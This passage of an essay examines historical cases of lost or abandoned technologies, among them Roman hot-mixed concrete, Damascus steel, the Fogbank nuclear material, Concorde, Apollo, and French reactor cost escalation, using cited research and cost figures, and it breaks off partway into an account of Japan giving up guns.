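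The Brindisi cores also had very few of the white lumps of lime that are common in Roman concrete. In *Hot mixing*, Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023) argued that the lumps came from a Roman technique in which builders combined quicklime with the ash and added water afterwards, so the mortar heated up from inside. Researchers had usually attributed the lumps to poor mixing or badly burned lime. In samples from the city wall of Privernum, near Rome, the lumps seemed to contain forms of calcium carbonate that develop where water is scarce, as it would be in a hot, drying mix.

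Seymour and colleagues also thought that the lumps could repair cracks. Water entering a crack dissolves some of the calcium, which crystallises again further along and fills the gap. They tested this by splitting cylinders of modern concrete made with and without quicklime, setting the halves half a millimetre apart and running water through the cracks for 30 days. The flow stopped in the concrete with quicklime but continued in the concrete without it. This is good evidence that lumps of lime can seal a crack, but weaker evidence about why Roman walls have lasted, because the test concrete was based on modern Portland cement.

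Most readers had understood Vitruvius to mean that builders slaked the lime before mixing it. Seymour and colleagues noticed that he used the word *macerata* for soaking lime for plaster but *extincta* for structural lime, and they suggested that *extincta* could cover lime slaked in the mix itself. A Roman builder would have known from shared practice which method he meant, but that practice was lost even though the text survived.

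In 2025 the same research group reported more direct evidence from a house in Pompeii that builders were repairing when Vesuvius erupted in AD 79. According to MIT News' *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology*, they found a dry heap of volcanic ash and pieces of quicklime, mixed before any water was added. This nearly settles how those builders worked. Admir Masic, who leads the group, guesses that later readers misinterpreted Vitruvius, who also mentions heat.

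It is harder to say how common hot mixing was. The ancient historian Ray Laurence, in Live Science's *This has re-written our understanding of Roman concrete manufacture*, doubted that one site could represent all Roman concrete, and pointed out that Pliny blamed bad mortar for the collapse of buildings in Rome. Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, studied a second-century latrine at Hadrian's Villa and found similar lumps but no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing. Incomplete burning, partial slaking and centuries of reaction with carbon dioxide could account for what they saw. The concrete was held together mainly by calcite, which formed slowly as the lime absorbed carbon dioxide from the air. Roman builders could not have known about this process because most of it happened after they died.

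Hot mixing was not a lost technique. Copsey (2019), in *Critical Review of Historic Literature Concerning Traditional Lime and Earth-Lime Mortars*, reviewed building texts from 160 BC to 1962 and found that hot-mixed lime was an ordinary mortar throughout that period. The British conservators who revived lime building after 1975 gave a different account and came to rely on materials with little historical precedent. They had the texts, but many had lost touch with the trade the texts described.

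The case for loss is stronger for Roman marine concrete. Its makers used volcanic ash from the Bay of Naples and shipped it as far as Caesarea, in what is now Israel, about 2,000 kilometres away. In a chapter of Ginalis's *Harbours of Byzantium* (2024), Robert Hohlfelder, one of the builders of the Brindisi block, lists six harbours his team examined that were in use in early Byzantine times. None has shown solid evidence of marine concrete from after the end of the second century AD. Hohlfelder once believed that Justinian's builders used it in the sixth century, but he now treats the question as open. If the practice did stop, the most likely reasons are economic, in that fewer harbours were being built and fewer ships were available to carry ash across the Mediterranean.

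Builders eventually found another way to make mortar that hardens under water. In 1756 the English engineer John Smeaton discovered that lime burned from impure limestone made the best mortar of this kind and, as Jackson (2022) explains, traced the effect to clay in the stone. His work led towards modern cement, which needs no volcanic ash.

News reports often make the loss sound greater than it was. Scientific American's *Pompeii Time Capsule Reveals Secrets to Durable Ancient Roman Cement*, for example, describes Roman cement as "far sturdier than what is used today". The Roman cores from Santa Liberata had a strength of about 8 megapascals, whereas ordinary structural concrete today reaches 20 to 40. Zhu and colleagues note that modern concrete usually fails because the steel bars inside it rust, and Roman concrete had no steel. Survivorship bias also makes Roman concrete look better than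 it was, because researchers can sample only the structures that survived.

Europeans lost the technique for building on land in only some places and for a limited time. Since 2023, scientists have learned more about how the Romans mixed their mortar and why it lasts. Roman builders knew the method but not why it made the mortar last.

### Damascus steel

Museums hold many swords and daggers from the sixteenth to the eighteenth centuries whose surfaces look like rippling water. Smiths forged these Damascus blades from wootz, a high-carbon steel that Indian makers melted in small crucibles and sold as ingots. The ripples are bands of hard iron carbide, which show up against the darker steel around them. Kiel University's *A Cross-Linked Glossary of Some Terms from the History of Metal Working* dates the last high-quality blade to about 1750 and the last poorer ones to the early 1900s.

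In 1985 the metallurgists Oleg Sherby and Jeffrey Wadsworth seemed to have explained the pattern in an article for Scientific American. They put it down to the way smiths cooled and forged steel with a very high carbon content. John Verhoeven, a metallurgist at Iowa State University, challenged them in 1987, beginning a long dispute that Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven* describes as a jousting tournament. Verhoeven thought that the steel itself had to be special, and worked with the bladesmith Alfred Pendray to test the idea. Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, in *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (1998), set out an explanation that works as follows:

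1. Some Indian ores contained traces of elements that readily combine with carbon, such as vanadium, and the traces passed into the ingots.
2. As an ingot solidified, the iron formed branching crystals, and the trace elements collected in the gaps between them.
3. The smith's hammer flattened these gaps into thin layers.
4. Each time the smith reheated the blade and let it cool, carbide particles formed mainly along those layers, until they made continuous bands.

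If this is right, a smith who bought ingots made from another ore could do everything correctly and still get a plain blade. He could not have found out why, because chemists did not discover vanadium until the nineteenth century. Verhoeven and colleagues think it likely that only certain regions of India had suitable ore. Once the ingots stopped producing the pattern, masters would have had little reason to teach the method, and the skills would have been lost.

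The strongest evidence is that the blades Verhoeven and Pendray made with the recipe have the surface pattern and internal structure of genuine Damascus blades, provided the steel contains a very small amount of vanadium or a similar element. *Damascus Steel Revisited* (2018), by Verhoeven, Pendray and colleagues, reported further experiments with quickly and slowly cooled ingots that supported the same explanation.

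Pendray also had to rediscover a forging technique. Ingots that contained phosphorus, as the old ones did, tended to crack when forged hot. The remedy was to pack each ingot in iron oxide scale and heat it for 10 to 12 hours at 1,100 to 1,200 °C, which gave it a skin of nearly pure iron that held it together. Pendray then obtained an old, half-forged bar from an Indian armoury and found that an Indian smith had done the same. Verhoeven and colleagues think that earlier bladesmiths in Paris, who had tried to forge Indian steel, did not know this technique. Any Indian master could have shown it to them in a day, though he would not have known about the role of vanadium.

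The evidence that a change of ore ended the craft is much less direct. Nobody has shown when the ore changed or identified the mine that ran out. The slow decline after 1750 could reflect a failing supply, but it could also reflect falling demand for fine swords as armies relied more on guns. *Damascus Steel and Crucible Steel in Central Asia* (2000) adds two complications. It describes Central Asia as another major producer of crucible steel, with a workshop at the ancient city of Merv, and it credits the Russian metallurgist Pavel Anosov with reproducing Damascus steel in the nineteenth century. Either Anosov's iron happened to contain suitable trace elements, or there is more than one way to get the pattern.

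If Anosov succeeded, the technique was never lost worldwide for long, since Indian smiths were still making poorer blades at the time. The loss was also small by Edgerton's measure, which compares a technique with the best alternative. Nineteenth-century smiths could make good swords from other steels, and the loss was mostly one of beauty.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry on Trident missiles. Fogbank is the best-documented modern case of this kind of loss, although its composition and purpose are secret. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the material from 1975 to 1989. The government then closed and dismantled the production plant.

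In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American stockpile, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and found that it needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later investigated why making more had proved so difficult. Its report, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), found that the NNSA had kept few records of how workers made the material in the 1980s, and that nearly all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

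The NNSA built a new plant to make Fogbank, but for a long time its product was not good enough. "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explained that the original process had depended on an impurity, which the modern process removed. The people who ran the old plant had not known that the impurity mattered.

The first refurbished W76 was ready in September 2008, a year late, according to the Arms Control Association. Edwards (2009), in *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles*, put the extra cost at $69 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) quotes a press figure of $23 million for the production facility. These are small sums for a nuclear weapons programme. Lost know-how was only one cause of the delay. The Arms Control Association also blames an unrealistic timetable, disagreements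 over safety procedures and poor oversight.

In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA described the difficulties as normal for any new plant that makes a complex material, although it accepted that retirements had made them worse. It said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. By contrast, Nuclear Watch New Mexico recalls that supporters of a new generation of warheads used the Fogbank trouble to argue that the country could not go on refurbishing old ones.

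Fogbank was a lapsed capability, since the government still had some records, samples of the material and laboratories that could analyse it. The records were poor, but better ones would have solved only part of the problem, because workers could not have recorded the importance of an impurity they had not noticed. Even if all the retired workers had come back and repeated the old procedure exactly, they could still have failed with the cleaner ingredients. A detailed record of where each ingredient came from and how suppliers had prepared it would have helped most.

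### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Fourteen years before GAO's report, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, had predicted losses of this kind on a larger scale. They argued that designing a nuclear weapon takes judgement as well as physics, and that designers learn this judgement from older designers and from testing. If design work stopped and no new generation learned this judgement, nuclear weapons would in "an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented, which opponents of nuclear disarmament often say is impossible. A country that wanted them again could not just copy the old ones and would have to go through something like the original invention.

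Their evidence came from the recollections of weapons designers and from the history of how the weapons spread. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

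It is harder to tell how much missing skills delayed later bomb programs, because a new nuclear state may lack many other things at once. Soviet scientists had detailed reports from spies at Los Alamos but did not test a bomb until 1949, and Britain did not test one until 1952, although several of its scientists had worked there. MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect such delays if documents and memories were not enough. But both countries also had to build plants to produce the material for a bomb, and this set much of the pace. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins with a long list of what a new nuclear state would need, including processing plants, computing power, money and institutions able to run a large construction project.

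The main reply is that later developers have an easier task than the first. They know that a bomb is possible, which the scientists of 1942 did not, and they have decades of published physics and much better computers and machine tools. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and by 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. They never had to build it, so the experiment did not test most of the workshop skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about. Physics Today raises the related question of where countries with new weapons programmes found their staff. If they were not hiring unemployed Soviet designers, they must have found people elsewhere, which suggests that people can learn the work without an experienced teacher, though more slowly.

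Both arguments can be right. Tacit knowledge does decay, and a country that rebuilt its weapons after fifty years would repeat many of its earlier mistakes, but it would almost certainly succeed faster than it did the first time. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense, weapons could be partly uninvented, to an extent that would depend on how many of the supporting skills and industries had also disappeared.

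Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that governments can make disarmament harder to reverse by dismantling the whole system and letting its tacit knowledge erode. Fogbank gives some idea of the likely effect. The United States lost the process for making this one material after about a decade of closure, and recovered it within another decade while the rest of its weapons complex was still running. A country that had closed everything would take longer, but the case gives no way to estimate how much longer.

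### What records, simulation and staff can preserve

Organisations that want to keep a difficult technique usually start with documents. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and teaches weapons knowledge, including the work of a dedicated research centre and new ways of training staff. Good records preserve dimensions, procedures and test results, so successors don't have to repeat experiments. They work best when they include failures, which are often harder to reconstruct than the final design. But writers tend to leave out whatever seems obvious or unimportant at the time.

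Simulation can replace some lost experience. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, and its designers now rely on computer models, smaller experiments and data from past tests. A model can show what follows from the physics people put into it, but it can't reveal the effect of an impurity or workshop practice that they left out. Designers also need old measurements to check the models against, so simulation can't make up for bad records.

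Experienced staff can preserve judgement, but only while they practise. A welder who has not made a particular joint for twenty years may remember how it looked but no longer be able to make it. Teams that keep building a product in small numbers also keep their suppliers and notice when an ingredient changes. But somebody must pay for products that nobody needs yet, which is why plants like the one at Oak Ridge close.

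Physical remains can preserve information that was never written down. Verhoeven's team cut up an old bar and confirmed that an Indian smith had used the heat treatment the team had already worked out. Masic's team used a heap of dry mortar at Pompeii to confirm the hot mixing they had proposed two years earlier. An organisation that is closing a plant would therefore benefit from keeping samples of its ingredients as well as its products.

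Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center relied on surviving engines when they studied the F-1. Five F-1s lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, and they last flew in 1973. NASA had kept the plans on microfilm, contrary to a popular story that it lost them. But the drawings did not record how welders and machinists had fitted parts by hand and made small adjustments to each engine. The workers kept those details in private notes or in their heads, and by 2012 many of them had died or retired.

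The Marshall engineers, some of whom were born after the last flight, took apart a stored F-1 and scanned its parts to build a computer model. They also refurbished its gas generator, the burner that drives the fuel and oxygen pumps, and fired it on a test stand in January 2013. Within about a year, a small team had recovered a working understanding of an engine that thousands of people had developed. They had the drawings, an original engine and modern instruments, and they did not have to make the parts from scratch.

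Making new F-1 engines by the old methods would have required training welders in skills that industry no longer used. The companies that proposed a new version, the F-1B, planned instead to use far fewer parts, so that modern machines could do much of the welders' work. NASA chose other boosters for its new rocket, and nobody has built a complete F-1 since the Apollo programme.

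## Technologies abandoned because they did not pay

Many working technologies go out of use while people still know how to make them, as the F-1 rocket engine did when Apollo ended. Too few people will pay what these technologies cost.

Technologies fail to pay for three main reasons. Sometimes a cheaper substitute appears. Sometimes the market is too small to cover the fixed costs of designing a product and setting up production. If the fixed costs are *F* and each unit costs *c* to make, a maker who sells *n* units must bring in *F*/*n* + *c* per unit to break even, so a product that would be cheap with thousands of buyers may be too expensive with only a dozen. And sometimes the cost of each unit rises as makers gain experience, although planners had expected it to fall.

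Only some of these cases count against progress. People who replace a technique with a better one lose nothing, but people who abandon a technique without replacing it can do less than before, even if they still have drawings of it.

### The camel and the cart

In the 1780s the French traveller Volney noted that there were no carts or wagons to be seen anywhere in Syria. Yet people probably first used wheeled vehicles in the Middle East, and the region had plenty of them in antiquity. Bulliet (1973), in *Why They Lost The Wheel*, dates their disappearance to the first four or five centuries AD, perhaps beginning earlier. People stopped using the wheel for transport but did not forget the principle, since potters kept their wheels and Syrian farmers kept their waterwheels.

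Bulliet, a historian of the Middle East, explains this by cost. In 301 the Roman emperor Diocletian's edict on maximum prices allowed a carrier 20 denarii a mile for a wagonload of 1,200 Roman pounds, and 8 denarii a mile for a camel-load of 600. Two camels could therefore carry the wagonload for 16 denarii, a fifth less. The edict's camel-load is about 430 modern pounds, within the 300 to 500 pounds Bulliet gives as a normal load.

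Camels were cheaper than ox carts because they ate desert plants that no other animal could use, while oxen needed fodder. A pack saddle took little wood, which was scarce in the region, and nomads bred and looked after the animals, so farmers and merchants did not have to. Ox carts were no faster than camels, which walked at about two and a half miles an hour.

The edict is limited evidence because its prices were legal ceilings, not records of what people paid, and they applied even in provinces that had no camels. The places where wagons survived are better evidence. People kept ox carts in northern Turkey and on the Caspian coast of Iran, where they could not breed camels. They also kept wagons in Central Asia, where they had a more efficient harness and did not breed camels intensively. A general decline in skill or prosperity would not explain why wagons lasted longest in those places.

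Bulliet also rejects the usual explanation that people in the Middle East stopped using wheels because the Roman and Persian roads fell into disrepair. Wagons crossed the Central Asian steppe and the American plains without paved roads, and dry Middle Eastern ground suited wheels better than European mud. He thinks the roads decayed because people no longer used wheels.

Price does not explain the timing, however, because camels had been cheaper in principle for centuries before they replaced wagons. According to Bulliet, the change had to wait until nomads had a better saddle and a long lance, which made them strong enough to control the desert trade routes. Camels then became common around farms and towns, farmers found it cheaper to hire one than to keep a wagon, and the wagon-making trade gradually died out.

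The loss was local, since Europeans and Central Asians went on making wagons. Turkish migrants brought some back in the eleventh century, along with the word *araba*, which Turkish and Arabic speakers still use for wheeled vehicles. But the camel was still cheaper, and wagons remained rare until Europeans introduced city carriages and then motor vehicles. Even during the Second World War, the Arabian American Oil Company often used camels because it could not get tyres for its trucks.

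The people of the region replaced carts, which worked well, with camels, which did the same job for less. On the whole this was progress, although a timeline of great inventions would show it as a step backward. *Camel Caravans as a Mode of Production in Postclassical Afro-Eurasia*, an interview with Bulliet, presents the change as anything but a retreat, and compares its effects on economic and political life to those of merchant capitalism elsewhere. But camels were not a perfect substitute, since they cannot carry a stone that weighs a ton. And once people had stopped using carts, they built towns with steps in the streets and alleys two feet wide, which made it harder to go back when wagons improved.

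### Concorde and its successors

When Concorde was retired, passengers lost a service that no other airline could offer. The aircraft flew at twice the speed of sound and took about three and a half hours between London and New York, half the usual time. British and French manufacturers built twenty, six of them for testing. British Airways and Air France flew seven each, starting in 1976. Concorde's only rival, the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144, made only 55 passenger flights.

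The British and French governments spent more than £1 billion, in the prices of the time, on developing Concorde. Airlines took out options on 74 aircraft during the 1960s. If they had bought them all, each aircraft would have had to recover about £14 million of the development cost. Fourteen entered service, so each had to recover more than £70 million, on top of its own construction cost.

The airlines let their options lapse partly because fuel prices rose steeply in 1973, and Concorde needed at least as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a jumbo jet with three or four times as many seats. Its noise also ruled out most of the possible routes. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 after the public complained about it in surveys, as Maharishi (2026) recounts in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*. Concorde was therefore partly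 a technology that people rejected, as well as an uneconomic one.

National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) reports that Concorde's fare was several times the price of a first-class ticket and that most flights were half empty. Other accounts put the fare only about a fifth above first class. In 1997 a return ticket between London and New York cost about $8,000, more than thirty times the cheapest fare, which most travellers could not afford.

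The British and French governments never recovered the money they spent developing Concorde, and the British government also covered British Airways' losses on it until 1984. The airline then bought its aircraft and spare parts for £16.5 million, raised fares and made an operating profit for most of the next sixteen years. Concorde was a commercial failure for the taxpayers who had paid the development cost *F*, but a modest success for the airline, which had to cover little more than the running cost *c*. A technology can stay in use for decades on these terms, but nobody will build a replacement.

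In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris, killing 113 people. Air travel slumped after the attacks of September 2001, maintenance was becoming more expensive, and Air France and British Airways retired the aircraft in 2003. Air forces kept flying supersonic jets, so the basic technique survived, but supersonic passenger service ended. Most travellers were better off with cheap seats on slower aircraft, but passengers could no longer cross the Atlantic in under four hours.

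Boom Supersonic, an American company, is making the main attempt to revive supersonic passenger service. Its planned airliner, Overture, would fly at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde, and take about four hours between New York and London. Over land it would slow to between Mach 1.1 and 1.3 and fly high, where differences in air temperature can bend the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, first exceeded Mach 1 in January 2025. National Geographic reports that it has done so six times without an audible boom.

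NASA is trying to make the sonic boom quieter. Its X-59, which has a very long nose to spread out the shock wave, first flew supersonically in June 2026, and witnesses described a quiet thump. Bernd Liebhardt of the German Aerospace Center warned that the design may not prevent the stronger booms that aircraft make when they accelerate or turn. Later in June, the FAA proposed noise standards that would replace the 1973 ban, as Revell (2026) reports in *'Lightning speed'*.

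Boom fired the core of its engine for the first time on 21 November 2026. *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the same core will go into 42-megawatt generators for AI data centres, which Boom plans to deliver from mid-2027, before any of its airliners flies. Airlines alone may be too small a market to pay for a new supersonic engine. Selling generators would spread the fixed cost over many more units, whereas Concorde's makers had no second market of this kind.

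Boom still has to finish the engine, build the aircraft and get both certified. It hopes for a first commercial flight in 2030. In October 2026 Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, a Boom customer, said of the earlier 2029 target, "It's going to take longer" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). If Boom meets its 2030 date, the world will have gone 27 years without supersonic passenger service.

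### Landing people on the Moon

NASA landed twelve people on the Moon in six missions between July 1969 and December 1972. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives a total of $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, which is more than $50 billion per landing. But most of that money went on development. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and another mission in 1973 would have cost a small fraction of the average. NASA cancelled three more planned landings even though it had already bought the rockets, and two Saturn Vs that could have flown became museum exhibits.

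Concorde had too few customers, and Apollo's only customer was the US government. In April 1961 President Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviet Union to the Moon, and Congress paid for Apollo largely to win that race. Once the race was over, no company or other government wanted to buy a landing. In its budget proposal for 1974, NASA stated that Apollo had met its objectives and that further funding "is not required".

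The ability to land people on the Moon lapsed, and nothing replaced it. Robots took over some of the science, and a Chinese probe brought back samples from the far side in 2024, so scientists lost less than the public did. The records survived, but the suppliers, workforce and factories did not.

NASA has been trying to recover it since 2017, when a presidential directive made the Moon the main goal of American human spaceflight. The programme is called Artemis. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, sets it beside its predecessor:

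| | Apollo | Artemis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost up to the first landing, in 2025 dollars | About $290 billion | About $105 billion (projected) |
| Spending per year | Up to $42 billion | About $6 billion on average |
| NASA's permanent staff | Nearly 35,000 in 1964 | About 14,000 in 2026 |

The comparison understates the cost of Artemis, because the $105 billion leaves out what NASA spent before 2017 on the rocket and crew capsule that Artemis uses, and what private companies are spending on the landers. Even so, NASA is probably paying much less than it did for Apollo. Apollo took just over eight years to go from Kennedy's speech to Congress to a landing, and Artemis will take more than ten.

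In April 2026 the Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon and back, the first people to go there since 1972. NASA had by then added an extra mission, Artemis III, in which a crew will practise docking with one or both commercial landers in Earth orbit. Its launch soon slipped from mid-2027 to late 2027 (*Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027*, 2026), and in October 2026 NASA still had no firm date (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*).

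The Moon landing should follow on Artemis IV in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will not choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers until tests show which is better, which leaves very little time. If NASA succeeds, people will have been unable to land on the Moon for at least 55 years, although nobody forgot that it was possible or, broadly, how to do it.

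### Wright's law

Technologies are less likely to become uneconomic if they get cheaper as people make more of them, and most manufactured goods do. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. His rule, Wright's law, is:

cost = *a* · *x*^(−*b*)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the number of units made so far and *b* measures how quickly the cost falls. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). A learning rate of 20 per cent corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32. If the first unit costs £1 million, the second costs £800,000, the fourth £640,000 and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about £107,000.

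Solar panels are the best-known falling example. According to Max Roser of Our World in Data, the price fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, after inflation, while the total capacity that makers had ever produced grew from about 0.3 megawatts to nearly 580,000. The learning rate follows in three steps:

1. Capacity grew about 1.9 million times, which is 20.9 doublings.
2. The price fell by a factor of 279, which is 8.1 halvings.
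3. So *b* is 8.1 divided by 20.9, or 0.39, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.39), or about 24 per cent.

Analysts who fit a curve to all the years, not just the first and last, usually get a figure nearer 20 per cent.

The formula describes a pattern without explaining it. Solar panels became cheaper partly because workers and engineers gained experience, but also because factories grew, materials became cheaper and governments paid for research. The formula also allows for costs that rise with production, in which case *b* and the learning rate are both negative.

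### French reactors

Nuclear power stations are the usual example of negative learning. France is the most surprising case, because it seemed the country most likely to make reactors cheaper by repetition. From the early 1970s it built 58 reactors of one basic type, which by 2000 supplied nearly 80 per cent of its electricity. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered them in large batches, regulation was stable and public opposition had almost no effect.

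*The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012) gives the average building time and cost for each batch. The capacity column adds up the batches in order, although some overlapped in time.

| Batch | Reactors | Total capacity so far (gigawatts) | Building time (months) | Cost per kilowatt (1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 5.6 | 63 | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 22.6 | 65 | 5,500 |
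| CP2 | 10 | 32.2 | 67 | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 43.3 | 78 | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 59.6 | 90 | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 65.9 | 126 | 11,000 to 13,300 |

Between the first batch and the fifth, total capacity doubled about 3.4 times and the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of 1.7. The cost therefore rose by about 17 per cent with each doubling, a learning rate of −17 per cent. If the N4 reactors are included at the upper figure, the learning rate is −32 per cent. Only four of the 58 reactors are N4s, so the calculation is very sensitive to the end point.

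Arnulf Grubler, an Austrian energy researcher, put the overall rise in costs at more than threefold in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009). He blames the rise mainly on changes to a design that worked. The early reactors followed an American design under licence from Westinghouse. EDF wanted bigger units, French manufacturers wanted more French parts, and the state nuclear research agency wanted a wholly French reactor, which became the N4. Planners had also overestimated demand. In 1973 they expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used only 430. When planners cut orders after 1981, builders stretched out the remaining work to keep their staff. He thinks safety improvements added little to the cost.

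Grubler's figures have a weakness: he inferred each reactor's cost with a model, because the French government had published only its annual spending. For the last reactor, Civaux-2, his best estimate was 20,200 francs per kilowatt, but the plausible range started at 10,100. In 2012 the Cour des Comptes, the French national audit court, published actual construction costs. In 2010 money, they rose from €1.07 million per megawatt at Fessenheim, the first plant, to €2.06 million at Chooz, the first N4 plant, and then fell to €1.37 million at Civaux, only 28 per cent more than at Fessenheim.

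Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used the court's data and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the rise in costs. Bigger reactors cost more per kilowatt, but costs fell as builders repeated the same size and type. This contradicts Grubler's estimates, in which the cost rose by a third over three batches of nearly identical 900-megawatt reactors. The court's recorded costs deserve more trust than Grubler's inferred ones. On either account, builders lost most of the benefit of experience each time they changed the design.

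Grubler also found that the reactors' running costs stayed flat, and that over the whole programme their electricity cost about 0.2 francs (three American cents) per kilowatt-hour, which he calls attractive. Rising construction costs make a technology uneconomic only when they exceed the cost of the alternatives.

### Whether reactors always become more expensive

Costs rose much faster in the United States. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke cites an increase from about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some later plants. Building times also grew, from 40–60 months for plants completed in the 1960s to 150–200 months by the late 1970s.

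In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) argued that researchers had generalised from unusual countries. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and they fell in some places and periods, most clearly in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

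Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that Lovering and colleagues had selected their data and ignored known problems with the French figures. They also objected to the use of overnight costs, which are what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. If a utility borrows at 5 per cent and spends evenly throughout construction, interest adds about 14 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes 63 months, as the first French ones did, and about 31 per cent to one that takes 126 months, as the N4s did.

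Overnight cost is the right measure for judging whether builders became better at building, and full cost for deciding whether a plant pays. The evidence from South Korea and elsewhere refutes the claim that costs always rise, but it does not show that they normally fall. Few utilities publish reliable accounts, so the criticism of the data applies to both sides.

Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, used five decades of American data to trace how each part of a plant's cost had changed. Plants that repeated an existing design cost more than the first of their kind, the opposite of what Wright's law predicts. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, not from the reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building,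 the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. In recent plants, workers were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had estimated.

These findings help to explain why reactors and solar panels differ. A factory makes millions of identical panels, so workers can correct mistakes quickly. A reactor is mostly a construction project, with a new site and a new workforce, and one late task may keep thousands of people waiting. Political opposition added delays in some countries, but it can't explain the French figures.

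Long gaps between projects make nuclear reactors more expensive to build. In 2007 EDF began building a new type of reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy, at an estimated cost of €3.3 billion. It joined the grid in December 2024, 17 years later, at a cost of about €13 billion. An official French review in 2019 partly blamed the industry's loss of skills during years when it built almost nothing. High costs had reduced orders, and the lack of orders then raised costs further.

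China has avoided this so far by building continuously. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that construction costs there roughly halved in the 2000s and have stayed about level since. Chinese companies typically finish a reactor in five or six years. They repeat a small number of designs, buy most components from domestic suppliers and borrow cheaply from state banks. The cost figures come largely from state-owned companies, and outsiders can't easily check them. The level trend also implies a learning rate close to zero, far below that of solar panels. That is still much better than France or the United States achieved, and China did it with reactors based largely on French and American designs.

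## Technologies given up or refused by choice

People sometimes refuse a technology that works and would benefit them, as Austrian voters did with the nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. A case counts as a refusal only if people actually held back and had strong reasons to go ahead. Several famous examples fail at least one of these conditions.

### Perrin's account of guns in Japan

The best-known example is Japan, the subject of *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Portuguese traders brought matchlocks, muskets fired with a smouldering cord, to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths were soon making thousands of them. *A Giant Step Back*, Watt's (1979) review of the book, gives some of Perrin's figures. One army took 10,000 gunners into a battle in 1575, and about twenty years later the Japanese could land 40,000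 in Korea. Perrin thought that Japan probably had more and better guns than any country in Europe.

In Perrin's account, the Japanese began to give up guns in 1603, when the Tokugawa family founded the shogunate, a military government that ruled until 1868. The samurai had spent years mastering the sword and resented peasants who could kill them after brief training. The government therefore turned gunmaking into a monopoly and allowed very little production. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a post by the blogger lupusyonderboy, reports that in 1607 the shogunate ordered gunsmiths to move to one town, where a Commissioner of Guns approved hardly any orders except the shogun's own. In the 1670s the government's standing order was for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. The shogun also paid gunsmiths to do nothing, and many of them took up swordmaking.

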